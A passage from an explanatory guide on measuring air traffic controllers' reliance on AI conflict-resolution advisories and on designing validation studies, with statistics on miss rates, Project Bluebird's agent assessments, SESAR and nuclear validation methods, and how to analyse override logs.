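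- **Modified advisories.** Controllers often change a turn slightly instead of rejecting it. Westin and colleagues recorded several grades of response, from accepting the advisory as given, through nudging the heading, to rejecting it. For d', a change that removes the error should count as a rejection, and a nudge to a right advisory as an acceptance. The assessor has to fix these rules before the trial.
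- **Reversed definitions.** *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats the error as the signal and correcting it as "yes". This leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a reader comparing studies has to check which definition each one uses.

### Judgements before and after advice

When Paul accepts the right turn, it counts as a hit, although he would have made the same turn without the tool. Schemmer and colleagues object to simple acceptance measures because they cannot distinguish good judgement about the advice from coincidence. Their method records the person's decision before and after the advice, and counts only cases where the person and the AI disagree at first.

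It produces two figures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Someone with perfect judgement would score 100% on both. The rise from 30% to 39% in the hotel experiment was in RAIR and was borderline significant (p = 0.05). RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations therefore seemed to help people accept good advice without making them much more likely to accept bad advice.

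*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a less welcome effect from explanations that use examples. They raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations but lowered RSR compared with no explanation, so people who saw examples relied more on the AI whether it was right or wrong.

Simpler before-and-after measures need more cautious interpretation. The switch fraction is how often people who first disagree with the AI change their answer to match it. The weight of advice is how far people move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these measures show how much people rely on an AI, but not whether that reliance is appropriate.

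Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed measure of appropriate reliance. Ten used the traditional approach, in which accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice is always appropriate. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third approach, based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. The choice of approach changes the result. For example, if a person and an AI are both right from the start, this counts as appropriate reliance under the traditional approach but is not counted under Schemmer's. Only two of the 22 experiments used participants with relevant expertise.

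In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined initial judgements with signal detection to analyse more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and tended to reject both. Another 16 sets of results, in which the AI also gave explanations, showed no clear overall gain in d'.

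This bias should not be compared directly with the one in the used-car experiment, where people were inclined to accept advice. The two look like opposites, but they come from different kinds of trial. Mishra and colleagues counted all the advice, including advice that participants would have agreed with anyway. Berger and colleagues counted only advice that contradicted an answer participants had already given, and people tend to stick to their answers.

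Recording controllers' first judgements also has two drawbacks. It makes them think before they see the advisory, which can change the behaviour the assessor wants to measure. It also provides few cases for calculating RAIR when controllers are experienced, because they are rarely wrong. If their own plans are unsafe in only five of 240 conflicts, RAIR depends on at most five cases. RSR is more useful for experienced controllers because it shows how often they abandon a good plan because of a bad advisory.

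### Comparison with the best possible decisions

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. People can't know for certain which advice is right when they decide, so a sensible decision can still turn out badly. The definition also counts all mistakes equally, even when the person's answer and the AI's were almost equally likely to be right.

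An alternative is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. This comparison measures how much of the possible gain people lose, and why, when their own answer differs from the AI's. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, while discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In an invented example, the controller's plan differs from the tool's advisory in 100 conflicts, and in each conflict exactly one of the two is safe. Thirty of the conflicts have storms nearby, and the controller's plan is the safe one in 27 of those. The tool's advisory is safe in 63 of the other 70.

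1. Always following the tool gives 66 safe outcomes (3 + 63), and always following the controller gives 34. The baseline is the better of these, 66.
2. The ideal is to follow the controller near storms and the tool elsewhere, which gives 90 (27 + 63). The possible gain is therefore 24.
3. The controllers actually follow the tool 80 times, 20 of them near storms. At the same success rates, they achieve 66 safe outcomes, no better than always following the tool.
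4. Someone who had to follow the tool 80 times but chose the best cases would follow it in all 70 conflicts without storms and only 10 near them. That gives 82.

Reliance loss is 90 − 82 = 8 outcomes, a third of the possible gain. Discrimination loss is 82 − 66 = 16 outcomes, the other two thirds. Telling controllers to follow the tool less often would recover at most 8 of these outcomes. To recover the rest, controllers have to learn in which conflicts to doubt the tool, perhaps with the help of a note such as "Weather not considered".

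Guo and colleagues found a similar result when they reanalysed an experiment on law-school admission questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied too much on the AI. People did rely on it slightly too much, but nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another reanalysis, of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also using people's answers. An experiment like that can't show whether people and an AI complement each other.

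The method can also use unequal payoffs, so that a loss of separation counts for more than a longer route. However, it needs a lot of data. Real conflicts differ in many ways, and a benchmark that treats each one as unique will overstate what an ideal controller could have known. Guo and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits to deal with this. For most organisations, d' and c are enough for routine use, and the benchmarks are worth the effort when someone has to decide what to fix.

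### Choosing a measure

The tool's level of automation limits the choice of measures. At level 1A, there is no advice to accept, so the assessor can test whether controllers predict and notice the conflicts that the tool misses. At 1B, controllers make a decision on every advisory, which suits d', c and measures of judgement before and after advice.

At 2A, an expired countdown counts as acceptance. The assessor can still calculate d', but needs eye tracking or a question soon afterwards to find out whether the controller looked at the turn. At 2B, where the tool and the controller reallocate tasks, questions asked during a pause should cover who is responsible for each task. At 3A, controllers rarely see individual advisories, so SAGAT, takeover times and tests in which an alert fails to appear are more informative.

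| Question | Measure | EASA levels it suits best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the controller know what the tool will do? | Prediction of the next output, in conflicts where the controller would do something else | 1B, 2A | Whether the controller knows the reason |
| Does the controller know which factors the tool uses? | Prediction after one input changes | 1B to 3A | Whether the controller remembers this under pressure |
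| What false beliefs does the controller hold? | Teach-back or a drawing | All with a controller | Speed of recognition |
| Can the controller catch the tool's errors in time? | Seeded errors, with a diagnosis afterwards | All with a controller | Performance when errors are very rare |
| Does the controller know what the traffic and the tool are doing now? | SAGAT, or SPAM if the simulation can't stop | 2A to 3A | Whether the controller will act safely |
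| Can controllers tell right advisories from wrong ones? | d', reported with c | 1B, 2A | Advice they would have agreed with anyway |
| Does the tool change their minds for better or worse? | RAIR and RSR | 1B | Behaviour when nobody asks for a plan first |
| Is the problem too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases? | Reliance loss and discrimination loss | 1B | Small effects, unless there are many decisions |
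| Did the controller check before the action went ahead? | Eye tracking | 2A | Whether the controller took in what was there |
| Does the controller's trust match the tool's reliability? | Estimated accuracy for each type of traffic, compared with test results | 1B to 3A | Whether behaviour follows the estimate |
| Is the explanation pleasant and easy to use? | Satisfaction and workload scales | All with a controller | Whether the controller understood it |

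## Running a validation study with controllers

Before the first run, a validation team has to decide which controllers to test, in what traffic, and which result would count as failure, in addition to knowing how to measure understanding.

*Integrated System Validation*, a method that O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues wrote for the US nuclear regulator in 1997, explains how validation differs from ordinary research. A researcher usually assumes that two conditions do not differ and looks for evidence that they do, whereas a validation team assumes that the system's performance is not acceptable and looks for evidence strong enough to overturn that assumption. A study too small to reveal a problem therefore counts against the tool.

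### The claim and its pass mark

A testable claim names the controllers, the level of automation, the traffic and the outcome. "Controllers understand the tool" is too vague. For the running example, the claim could be that controllers who have passed the course, using the tool at EASA's level 1B in this sector, stop at least 90% of its wrong advisories before the pilot receives an instruction. The team should record the claim, the pass mark and the scoring rules in a dated document before anyone sees a result.

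O'Hara and colleagues list four possible bases for a pass mark: a stated requirement, a benchmark, norms and expert judgement. The 5-mile rule is a requirement, and controllers' performance without the tool is a benchmark. Norms come from many earlier systems, and AI advisory tools don't have enough history to supply them. Expert judgement is the easiest to adjust to fit the results, so the experts should set their pass mark before the runs.

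The pass mark should also allow for people doing worse at work than in a simulator. The company NuScale did this when it tested whether six operators could run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. According to *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety evaluation of the design, operators had to finish each important action within a set percentage of the time available. If they took longer, the scenario failed, even if they met the real deadline. The percentages are withheld from the published evaluation, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the test was.

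With a limit of 75%, the takeover described earlier would fail under the same rule, even though the aircraft stay more than 5 miles apart. The 30-degree turn had to take effect within 163 seconds of the alert, and the controller needed 125 seconds, or 77% of the time available.

### What each kind of trial can show

A full simulation is expensive and comes late, when changing the design is hard. Idaho National Laboratory recommends verification and validation throughout the design of a control room, not only at the final integrated test. Cheaper trials can answer some of the questions earlier:

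| Trial | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough | Controllers talk through a conflict using sketches or a prototype | Missing information, confusing words, unclear responsibilities | Whether controllers notice anything under time pressure |
| Part-task test | Controllers do one piece of the job, such as judging 40 advisories in a row | Whether they can tell right advisories from wrong ones, with plenty of data per person | Whether they would look at the advisory at all on a busy sector |
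| Real-time simulation | Controllers work a whole sector at normal speed, with radio calls and seeded errors | Whether they catch errors and take over in time | Behaviour after months of routine use, or when errors are very rare |
| Shadow trial | The tool runs on live traffic, but nobody acts on its output | How often the tool is wrong in real traffic, and in which conditions | What happens when a responsible controller relies on it |

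The ARTIMATION experiment was a part-task test in which controllers judged one conflict at a time. Its results are informative about the displays but provide little evidence about managing a full sector.

A shadow trial is the best way to measure the tool's real error rate. If 20 of 1,000 advisories are wrong, the rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. The controller on duty will usually have solved the conflict in another way, so the team has to calculate what would have happened if the aircraft had followed the advisory. A second controller can sit beside the live position and judge the advisories, but that person knows their judgments won't affect the traffic.

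### Participants and scenarios

The people who will use the system should test it, and O'Hara and colleagues rule out training staff and engineers as substitutes. They also exclude members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen because they are known to be good. A controller who attended the design workshops already knows from them that the conflict tool has no weather data, so including that controller would make the display and the course look better than they are.

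Students are cheaper and easier to recruit than working controllers. They are good enough for finding a confusing label, but their results don't carry over directly to controllers. Students may miss bad turns that an experienced controller would recognise, though they are less prone to Paul's mistake.

The scenarios should include conditions that people find hard. Under the nuclear method, they should cover high workload, sudden changes in workload, fatigue, and situations designed to provoke errors. The sample should not be filled with scenarios that are easy to run, familiar, or bound to end well. For controllers, a useful scenario could be 40 quiet minutes followed by a line of storms, with pilots asking to leave their routes while the tool continues to advise turns.

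Seeded errors should be of known kinds, ideally ones the tool has made in testing or a shadow trial. The study can use the same four types as the training course, but it needs new examples of each, or it will test the controllers' memory of the course. It also needs plenty of correct advisories, including some odd ones, to show whether controllers reject anything that looks unusual.

The hardest choice is how often to seed errors. As in training, the real rate of 2% would produce too few errors in the time available, so most teams will have to raise it, which can make controllers more alert than they would be at work. Each controller's response to the first error is therefore the most representative of normal work, because they have no reason yet to be suspicious. That error should come after a long stretch of good advisories, and the team should report the responses to it separately.

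### Separating the explanation from the advisory

A validation study needs three conditions to separate the effect of the advisory from the effect of its explanation: the conflict highlighted with no advisory, the advisory alone, and the advisory with its explanation. If the study compares only controllers who have the full tool with controllers who have none, any difference could come from the advisory, the explanation or both.

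Suppose that, in conflicts where the tool's advice is wrong, controllers find a safe solution 90% of the time with no advisory, 70% with the advisory alone and 82% with the explanation added. The explanation raises the success rate by 12 percentage points compared with the advisory alone, but the rate with the complete tool is still 8 points lower than with no advisory. Either figure could truthfully be reported alone to promote or criticise the tool, so the organisation needs both, along with the results for conflicts where the tool is right.

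If each controller works in all three conditions, the order matters because people improve with practice and then tire. If one condition always comes last, its results will be better or worse for reasons unrelated to the display. Three conditions have six possible orders, so a study with 12 controllers can assign two to each order. The traffic scenarios also have to rotate among the displays, so that the hardest one isn't always paired with the same display. O'Hara and colleagues recommend balancing scenarios deliberately, because random assignment only evens out the differences between them when there are many crews.

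Balancing the order of conditions doesn't remove what controllers learn from the explanations. A controller who has read "Weather not considered" still knows it in the next run, when the text is no longer shown. Half the controllers would bring that knowledge to the advisory-only condition, and the study would underestimate the explanation's effect. Separate groups are better for this comparison, although they require more people.

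Each level of automation needs its own test, as in the TAPAS trials. A controller who judges advisories well at level 1B may still fail to stop a bad turn in time at level 2A. Averaging results across levels can hide a failure at one of them.

### Training, running and debriefing

Controllers who are still learning the tool get better from run to run, and that improvement can look like an effect of the display. The nuclear method therefore calls for training participants until their performance is stable and testing them before the trial begins. The training has to resemble what real users will get. A study whose participants had three days of coaching from the developers doesn't support a claim about controllers who will get an afternoon of training. If a participant needs extra training to reach the standard, the report should say how many hours, because future users may need it too.

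The next step is a pilot run with people who won't take part in the study. It usually reveals a seeded error that is impossible to notice, one that is obvious, or a failure in the recording.

During the runs, everyone should get the same written briefing, and the staff who play pilots and neighbouring sectors should have scripted answers to likely questions. Without a script, someone playing a pilot may try to help by mentioning the storm. Where possible, neither the participants nor the people scoring them should know which result the team expects. An observer in the room can see which display is in use, but someone else can score the aircraft tracks and radio recordings without knowing which one was used.

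The interviewer should debrief each controller only after all of that controller's runs, because the spacecraft experiment suggests that feedback after each run would train the controller during the study. The interviewer should first ask which advisories the controller doubted and why, and only then reveal the seeded errors. The interviewer should also ask whether the controller expected errors, and request that they not describe the errors to colleagues who have yet to take part.

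For the analysis, O'Hara and colleagues want someone independent to check the calculations and the team to compare several measures to see whether they agree. If controllers catch every error but their eye movements show that they rarely looked at the weather, the good result may be partly due to luck.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose controllers face 30 seeded errors and catch them all. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. If it were p, the chance of no misses in n independent events would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean result is the 95% upper bound:

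p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 events this gives 9.5%, which means that controllers who miss nearly one error in ten would still get a perfect score in one study out of 20.

| Independent errors, all caught | The true miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

One miss in 30 errors raises the upper bound to about 15%. Showing that the miss rate is under 1% would take 473 errors with one miss, instead of 299 with none.

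The formula assumes that events are independent, but errors that the same controller faces are not. A controller who thinks the tool allows for weather may miss every turn towards a storm. The total number of events therefore has to be divided by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of events per controller and r is the correlation between events within one person. Twelve controllers with five events each give 60 events. With a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1.8, so the 60 events count as about 33 independent ones, and the upper bound after a perfect result rises from 4.9% to 8.6%.

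Giving each controller more errors helps less than recruiting more controllers. With 20 events each, the 12 controllers would face 240 errors, but these would count as only 50. By this formula, the errors faced by 12 controllers can never count as more than 60, because 12 ÷ 0.2 = 60. Recruiting 48 controllers with five events each also produces 240 errors, but these count as 133. The formula is only approximate when misses are rare, but it is good enough for deciding whether to pay for more hours or more people.

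The claim in the running example was that controllers stop at least 90% of wrong advisories. A study of twelve controllers with five errors each can support this claim only if nobody misses an error. Controllers with a true miss rate of just 2% would have only about an even chance of passing, so the team might reject a good design. With more controllers, the study could allow a few misses and still support the claim.

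Comparing two displays also takes more people than most studies recruit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of errors caught, each group needs about 80 independent events. With five errors per controller and the same correlation, that means 29 controllers per group. If a study with six in each group finds "no significant difference", that result is very weak evidence about whether the displays differ.

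Measuring rare failures takes a large number of controllers. Showing a miss rate under 1% with five errors per controller would take about 108 controllers and no misses, and many organisations don't have that many controllers who work with the same tool. A simulation therefore can't support a claim that controllers will catch all but one error in 1,000.

The study can supply the controllers' miss rate for a wider risk calculation. If 2% of advisories are wrong and controllers miss at most 9.5% of those, up to 1.9 in every 1,000 advisories will be wrong and go unnoticed. If a separate conflict alert misses one in 100 of the dangerous cases, the combined figure falls to about 1.9 in 100,000, provided the alert and the controller fail for unrelated reasons. A radar error that affects both would violate that assumption. The miss rate may also be higher in service than in the simulator, where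 errors were more frequent, so the safety case should rest mainly on the alert and on data collected after the tool enters service.

### Project Bluebird's test of two agents

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has developed a demanding way to assess the software. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project adapted the simulator assessments from NATS's five-month basic course for trainee controllers. These assessments follow requirements of the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. In 15 workshops, working controllers and instructors decided which of the course's objectives a machine should meet.

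The agent controls traffic in a fictional sector for three half-hour exercises, which the project keeps hidden beforehand, as the college does with its trainees. An instructor watches each run and writes a report, grading safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then considers the reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in all four to pass. The assessor weighs the evidence rather than applying a fixed pass score, and gives a pattern of errors more weight than an isolated slip.

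Neither agent passed. Falcon, which searches for efficient routes by optimisation, was satisfactory only in coordination when the project tested it in January 2025. Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, was unsatisfactory in everything. In August 2025, after its developers had revised it, Hawk was satisfactory in everything except safety. The second round seems to have used the same three exercises, and by then the developers had read the assessors' comments on the first round, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new traffic.

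The safety grades are the most useful finding for anyone planning a study with controllers. Both agents kept all aircraft separated, but they failed on safety because they sometimes relied on their predictions being right. Trainees learn to give instructions that remain safe if the wind changes or a pilot responds late. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation by Hawk. A study that counted only losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect result. Because actual losses are so rare, grading whether controllers ensured separation also gives a team many more events to analyse.

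Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors agree with each other. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 replayed runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they agreed as closely on the agents as on the trainees. The researchers describe this as strong agreement. It is far better than chance, but a borderline grade could still depend on which instructor gave it, so a team using the method would benefit from having two instructors grade every run.

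The framework tests the agent alone, so no controller worked with Hawk or Falcon in these assessments. The project left communication and human factors out of scope for now. The grades therefore don't measure whether a controller could predict Hawk's next instruction, notice a bad one or take over in time. The instructors' reports could still help a team study those questions, because they describe mistakes that real software made in realistic traffic, which would be more convincing than invented ones. The team could replay those runs, stop just before a mistake and ask controllers what they expect to happen.

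### The SESAR and nuclear processes

Europe's SESAR research programme has a Human Performance Assessment Process, in which a project must prove each claim about people that it relies on. Biede and Pelchen-Medwed (2017), in *Effectiveness of the application of the Human Performance Assessment Process in SESAR*, describe its four steps: understand the concept, work out what it means for people, improve and validate the concept, and report the findings.

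The arguments form a tree with four main branches: human roles, the human and the system, teams and communication, and transition factors such as training and staffing. One branch starts with the argument that the human's role fits human capabilities and limitations. This leads down to the argument that responsibilities are clear and complete, and then to the argument that the description of those responsibilities covers every task. For each argument at the lowest level, the team states the evidence needed and chooses an activity to produce it, such as a task analysis, a workshop or a real-time simulation.

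The tree makes it hard to forget a topic, but some arguments can have much stronger evidence than others. A reader should check whether the support for "controllers can take over in time" comes from a simulation or a discussion. The reports make this fairly easy. The SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 53B SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3*, on improved tools for detecting and resolving conflicts, includes both the assessment plan and the results, so a reader can look for planned activities that never took place.

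In the programme's first phase, which ended in 2016, projects often skipped the process. Of 32 areas of work, 21 needed an assessment, and Biede and Pelchen-Medwed found that 13 applied the process. The reasons included a lack of specialists and the difficulty of bringing an outsider into a project already under way. Operational or validation staff sometimes did the human-factors work themselves.

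The NRC's review guide, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3* (O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger, 2012), covers twelve elements of a human-factors programme, from task analysis to monitoring after the plant opens. It requires integrated system validation, which it defines as performance-based tests of whether hardware, software and personnel together meet performance requirements and support safe operation. Two other checks compare the interface with the tasks it must support and with design guidelines.

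The 1997 method behind these tests asks whether a result in the simulator justifies a prediction about the real plant. Its answer depends on four kinds of validity:

- **System representation:** the simulator, the people and the events resemble the real ones. The method insists on the complete interface, because a partial one hides problems such as searching for the right window while an alarm sounds.
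- **Performance representation:** the measures cover what matters, from the operators' awareness to the state of the plant.
- **Test design:** nothing in the procedure, such as coaching or a fixed order, could have produced the result.
- **Statistical conclusion:** the data are sufficient for the claim, with a margin for conditions that the test did not include.

Even when a design meets all four, the method shows only that the tests have failed to invalidate the design. These tests don't usually cover organisational influences such as safety culture or pressure to keep production going.

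A full validation study would be excessive for a small change. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) lets reviewers concentrate on the riskiest human actions in new kinds of reactor, because the existing guide is written for large conventional ones. Braarud, Svengren and colleagues (2019) propose a graded validation for upgrades that don't affect safety systems. An air traffic organisation could likewise reserve the full study for a new tool or a new level of automation, and use a part-task test for an update that changes one kind of advisory.

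The two processes work well together because SESAR's tree is better for finding the claims that need testing, and the nuclear method has stricter rules for testing them.

### Faults to look for in a report

Many faults are visible without the raw data:

| What the report contains | What may be wrong | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A pass mark that appears only in the results | The team may have chosen it after seeing the data | The dated study plan |
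| "Experienced controllers" with no account of how the team found them | They may have helped design the tool | Their employer, experience and earlier involvement |
| High acceptance, but no mention of wrong advisories | The study could not detect over-reliance | The number and kinds of errors, and how many controllers caught |
| A comparison between the full tool and no tool | The explanation may get credit for the advisory | Results for the advisory without its explanation |
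| The new display always last | Practice may explain the improvement | The order for each participant |
| A total such as "240 events", with no breakdown | A few people may have supplied most of the data | Events and misses for each controller |
| "No significant difference, so the tool is safe" | The study may have been too small to find one | The confidence interval, compared with the pass mark |
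| Fewer participants in the analysis than in the trial | The team may have dropped those who did badly | The reason for each exclusion, and the result with everyone included |
| One overall result for several levels of automation | Good results at one level may hide poor ones at another | Separate results for each level |
| No seeded error that anyone missed | The errors may have been too obvious | Recordings of the errors, and the results of the pilot run |

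## Returning lessons to the developers

In live traffic, controllers will find faults that the validation study missed. The developers can't use a remark such as "that turn was too small" until someone has worked out what caused the problem and what to change.

### From an observation to a change

The path has seven steps:

1. Record the traffic, the advisory, the controller's response and the controller's own words.
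2. Sort the report by urgency. An advisory that would have brought two aircraft too close may mean restricting the tool that day, while a badly chosen colour can wait for a monthly review.
3. Find the cause, with a controller and a developer looking at the same replay. The controller knows why the turn was unsuitable, and the developer knows what the tool calculated.
4. Decide who will act and by when, or write down why nobody will.
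5. Change the model, the display, the procedure or the course.
6. Retest with the original case, with similar cases, and with cases that worked before.
7. Tell the controllers, starting with the one who reported it.

Finding the cause is difficult because different faults can lead to the same complaint. For example, a controller might accept the 15-degree turn for aircraft A, which the tool predicted would leave it 6.5 miles from B, and later report that the turn was too small.

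| Fault in | What happened | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The tool assumed the wrong speed for A, which passed 4.8 miles from B | The controller gave the turn promptly, and a replay also falls short |
| The explanation | The tool had recalculated the distance as 5.3 miles after the wind changed, but the screen still showed 6.5 | The recorded calculation and the recorded screen differ |
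| The procedure | The controller had to phone the next sector first and gave the turn two minutes late, so A passed 5.6 miles from B | The times of the acceptance and the radio call, and a replay in which a prompt turn gives 6.5 miles |
| The training | A passed 6.5 miles from B, as predicted, but the controller thought the tool aimed for 8 | The prediction matches the result, and the controller states the wrong target when asked |

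The investigators should rule out the first three before settling on training. Retraining controllers appeals to developers because it leaves the software unchanged. If many controllers who passed the course believe the tool aims for 8 miles, something on the display or in the course probably gave them that idea.

### Two remarks about Hawk

While watching a tool, controllers often make comments that they would leave out of a written report. Besides formally assessing its agents, Project Bluebird had controllers think aloud as they watched the agents Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* presents the preliminary findings.

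The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant because they limited what it could safely do with the selected one. Hawk marks any aircraft that might lose separation from the selected one. Falcon starts with the aircraft that affect the selected one, adds those that affect them in turn, and optimises all their routes together. The display also listed each agent's recent instructions and drew Falcon's planned routes. Hawk plans only its next instruction, so controllers had to infer any longer strategy from what it had already done. Controllers found Hawk easier to follow. Falcon's complete plans were useful, but there was "a lot to interpret".

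One remark was about the 12-knot catch-up described earlier, which the controllers thought too slow for Hawk to mark. The other was about AKK8, an aircraft that Hawk was still giving headings to, although the controllers thought it could have gone back to navigating its own route. They called this "over controlling" and could not understand why Hawk did it.

A developer who took the first remark literally might tell Hawk to ignore any catch-up of 12 knots or less, which would be dangerous. At 12 knots, the gap shrinks by one mile every five minutes. Two aircraft 15 miles apart would take 50 minutes to come within 5 miles of each other, but two aircraft 6 miles apart would take only five. The requirement therefore has to include the gap as well as the speed. With invented limits, it could be:

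*Mark a catch-up as relevant if the gap would fall below 7 miles within 15 minutes, assuming a closing speed 10 knots higher than measured.*

For a measured speed of 12 knots, the calculation uses 22 knots, at which a pair closes by 5.5 miles in 15 minutes. Hawk should leave a pair 15 miles apart unmarked, because 9.5 miles would remain, and mark a pair 10 miles apart, because only 4.5 miles would remain. The test needs both kinds of pair, because Hawk could pass a test with only the 15-mile kind by marking nothing.

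The remark about AKK8 needs some investigation first. If Hawk's records show that another aircraft was blocking the route, its decision may have been sound, and the fault is that the display didn't make the reason clear. If nothing was in the way, the fault is in Hawk's rules, and the requirement could be:

*When an aircraft could resume its own navigation and stay at least 7 miles from all others at its level for 15 minutes, release it within one minute. No more than one released aircraft in 50 may need a new heading in the next five minutes.*

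The second sentence is there to stop Hawk from meeting the time limit by releasing aircraft too early. The developer can check both conditions automatically on recorded traffic, then show the new version to the controllers who made the remark.

The study is a good source of requirements like these, but it can't show how common the faults are. The paper quotes only a few remarks and doesn't say how many controllers took part. The controllers also watched the agents rather than working with them. Still, one of their comments is a good reason to fix small faults that recur. When an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, the controllers described "increasing" negativity towards it. The researchers conclude that controllers may distrust even a safe, transparent agent if its work falls below their professional standards.

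### What to record

Developers can investigate a remark only if they can find the traffic it refers to. Under EASA's objective EXP-09, the applicant should provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after the event, how the tool behaved and how it interacted with the user. The guidance distinguishes three uses:

| Use | Who does it | What they look for | Example for the conflict tool |
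|---|---|---|---|
| Safety monitoring | The organisation that uses the tool | Whether operations remain safe and precautions work | Controllers have stopped checking the weather before they accept a turn |
| Continuous assessment | The applicant, usually the supplier | Departures from expected behaviour, and traffic that no longer matches the operating limits | A new route has brought far more climbing aircraft than the training data contained |
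| Accident investigation | Official safety investigators | The exact sequence of events, and where the tool and the user stopped working together properly | The controller believed that the tool had sent the turn, but it had not |

Recording should start automatically, no later than the tool does, and continue while the tool is running. For the two kinds of monitoring, EASA wants enough data to establish the nature, time and severity of each departure from expected behaviour, to reconstruct the inputs and outputs around it, and to follow trends over longer periods. Objective EXP-08 adds the results of the tool's own checks on its operating limits, performance and confidence. An accident investigation may also need voice recordings or images of what the user did at the workstation. One recording system can serve more than one use and is often better kept separate from the tool.

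For aircraft A and B, a useful record would contain the software version, the tracks and wind forecast that the tool used, its advisory, the exact contents of the screen, the controller's response, the instruction to the pilot and the tracks that followed. It should also contain the weather display, because without it Mara would appear to have rejected a good turn for no reason.

Automatic monitoring can detect unexpected behaviour only if someone has defined what to expect. Until a requirement states when Hawk should release an aircraft like AKK8, the monitoring can't flag Hawk for holding it on a heading ten minutes too long. Each requirement that comes from a controller's remark therefore also adds a check to the monitoring.

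### Reading an override log

Suppose the conflict tool gives 1,000 advisories in a month, and controllers reject 120 of them. They reject 70 of the 100 advisories about aircraft descending towards the same airport (70%), but only 50 of the other 900 (5.6%).

The investigators first check who made the 70 rejections. In this example, 26 of the 30 controllers made at least one, which suggests a fault in the tool or the procedure. If three controllers had made 60 of the rejections, their habits or training would be the most likely cause. The controllers explain that an agreement with the next sector requires these aircraft to arrive on a fixed route. Nobody had told the developers about the agreement.

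The investigators then replay all 120 rejected advisories, the 30 that controllers accepted in the same traffic, and a random sample of 170 of the other 850 acceptances. No aircraft flew the rejected turns, so the replay has to simulate them. For accepted turns, it has to leave out any later instructions from the controller, because a correction would make a bad turn look good.

| Result of the replay | Rejected, airport traffic | Rejected, other traffic | Accepted, airport traffic | Accepted, other traffic (estimated) |
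|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft would have come too close | 8 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Safe, but broke the agreement | 44 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Safe and usable | 18 | 48 | 16 | 840 |
| Total | 70 | 50 | 30 | 850 |

Only ten of the 120 rejected advisories were unsafe. Controllers also accepted about 12 unsafe ones, so an investigation limited to rejections would have missed more than half of the unsafe advisories. The estimate of ten in the last column is rough because it is based on only two errors in the sample, and the true number could be from two to about 33.

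Giving the tool the terms of the agreement would deal with 56 unsuitable advisories. The developers have to investigate separately why ten others in the same traffic were unsafe.

The 66 rejections of safe and usable advisories are unsurprising. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which draws on the MAHALO and ARTIMATION trials, reports that controllers rejected some valid solutions simply because they would have solved the conflict differently. Some of its guidelines recommend adapting tools to individual preferences, partly to raise acceptance. Others recommend that a tool do more than copy people and that it give its reasons when its solution differs from theirs.

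Retraining the model on the log, with every accepted advisory labelled good and every rejected one labelled bad, would teach it what controllers tend to accept. In this example, 110 safe advisories would be labelled bad, although 44 of them did break the agreement, and about 12 unsafe ones would be labelled good. If controllers overlook storms when they are busy, the model would learn that turns towards storms are fine. The next log would probably contain fewer rejections, which the developer could mistake for progress. The errors that controllers miss would still be there, and the tool would have stopped offering some sound solutions that controllers hadn't thought of.

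Cocchioni and colleagues warn that a model trained to mimic one controller may make the whole system perform worse. They recommend judging such tools against performance targets. Retraining on the replay results is safer than retraining on the clicks. It is also safer to hold back some reviewed cases for testing and to treat the retrained model as an update that needs its own checks and briefing.

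### The Patriot losses of 2003

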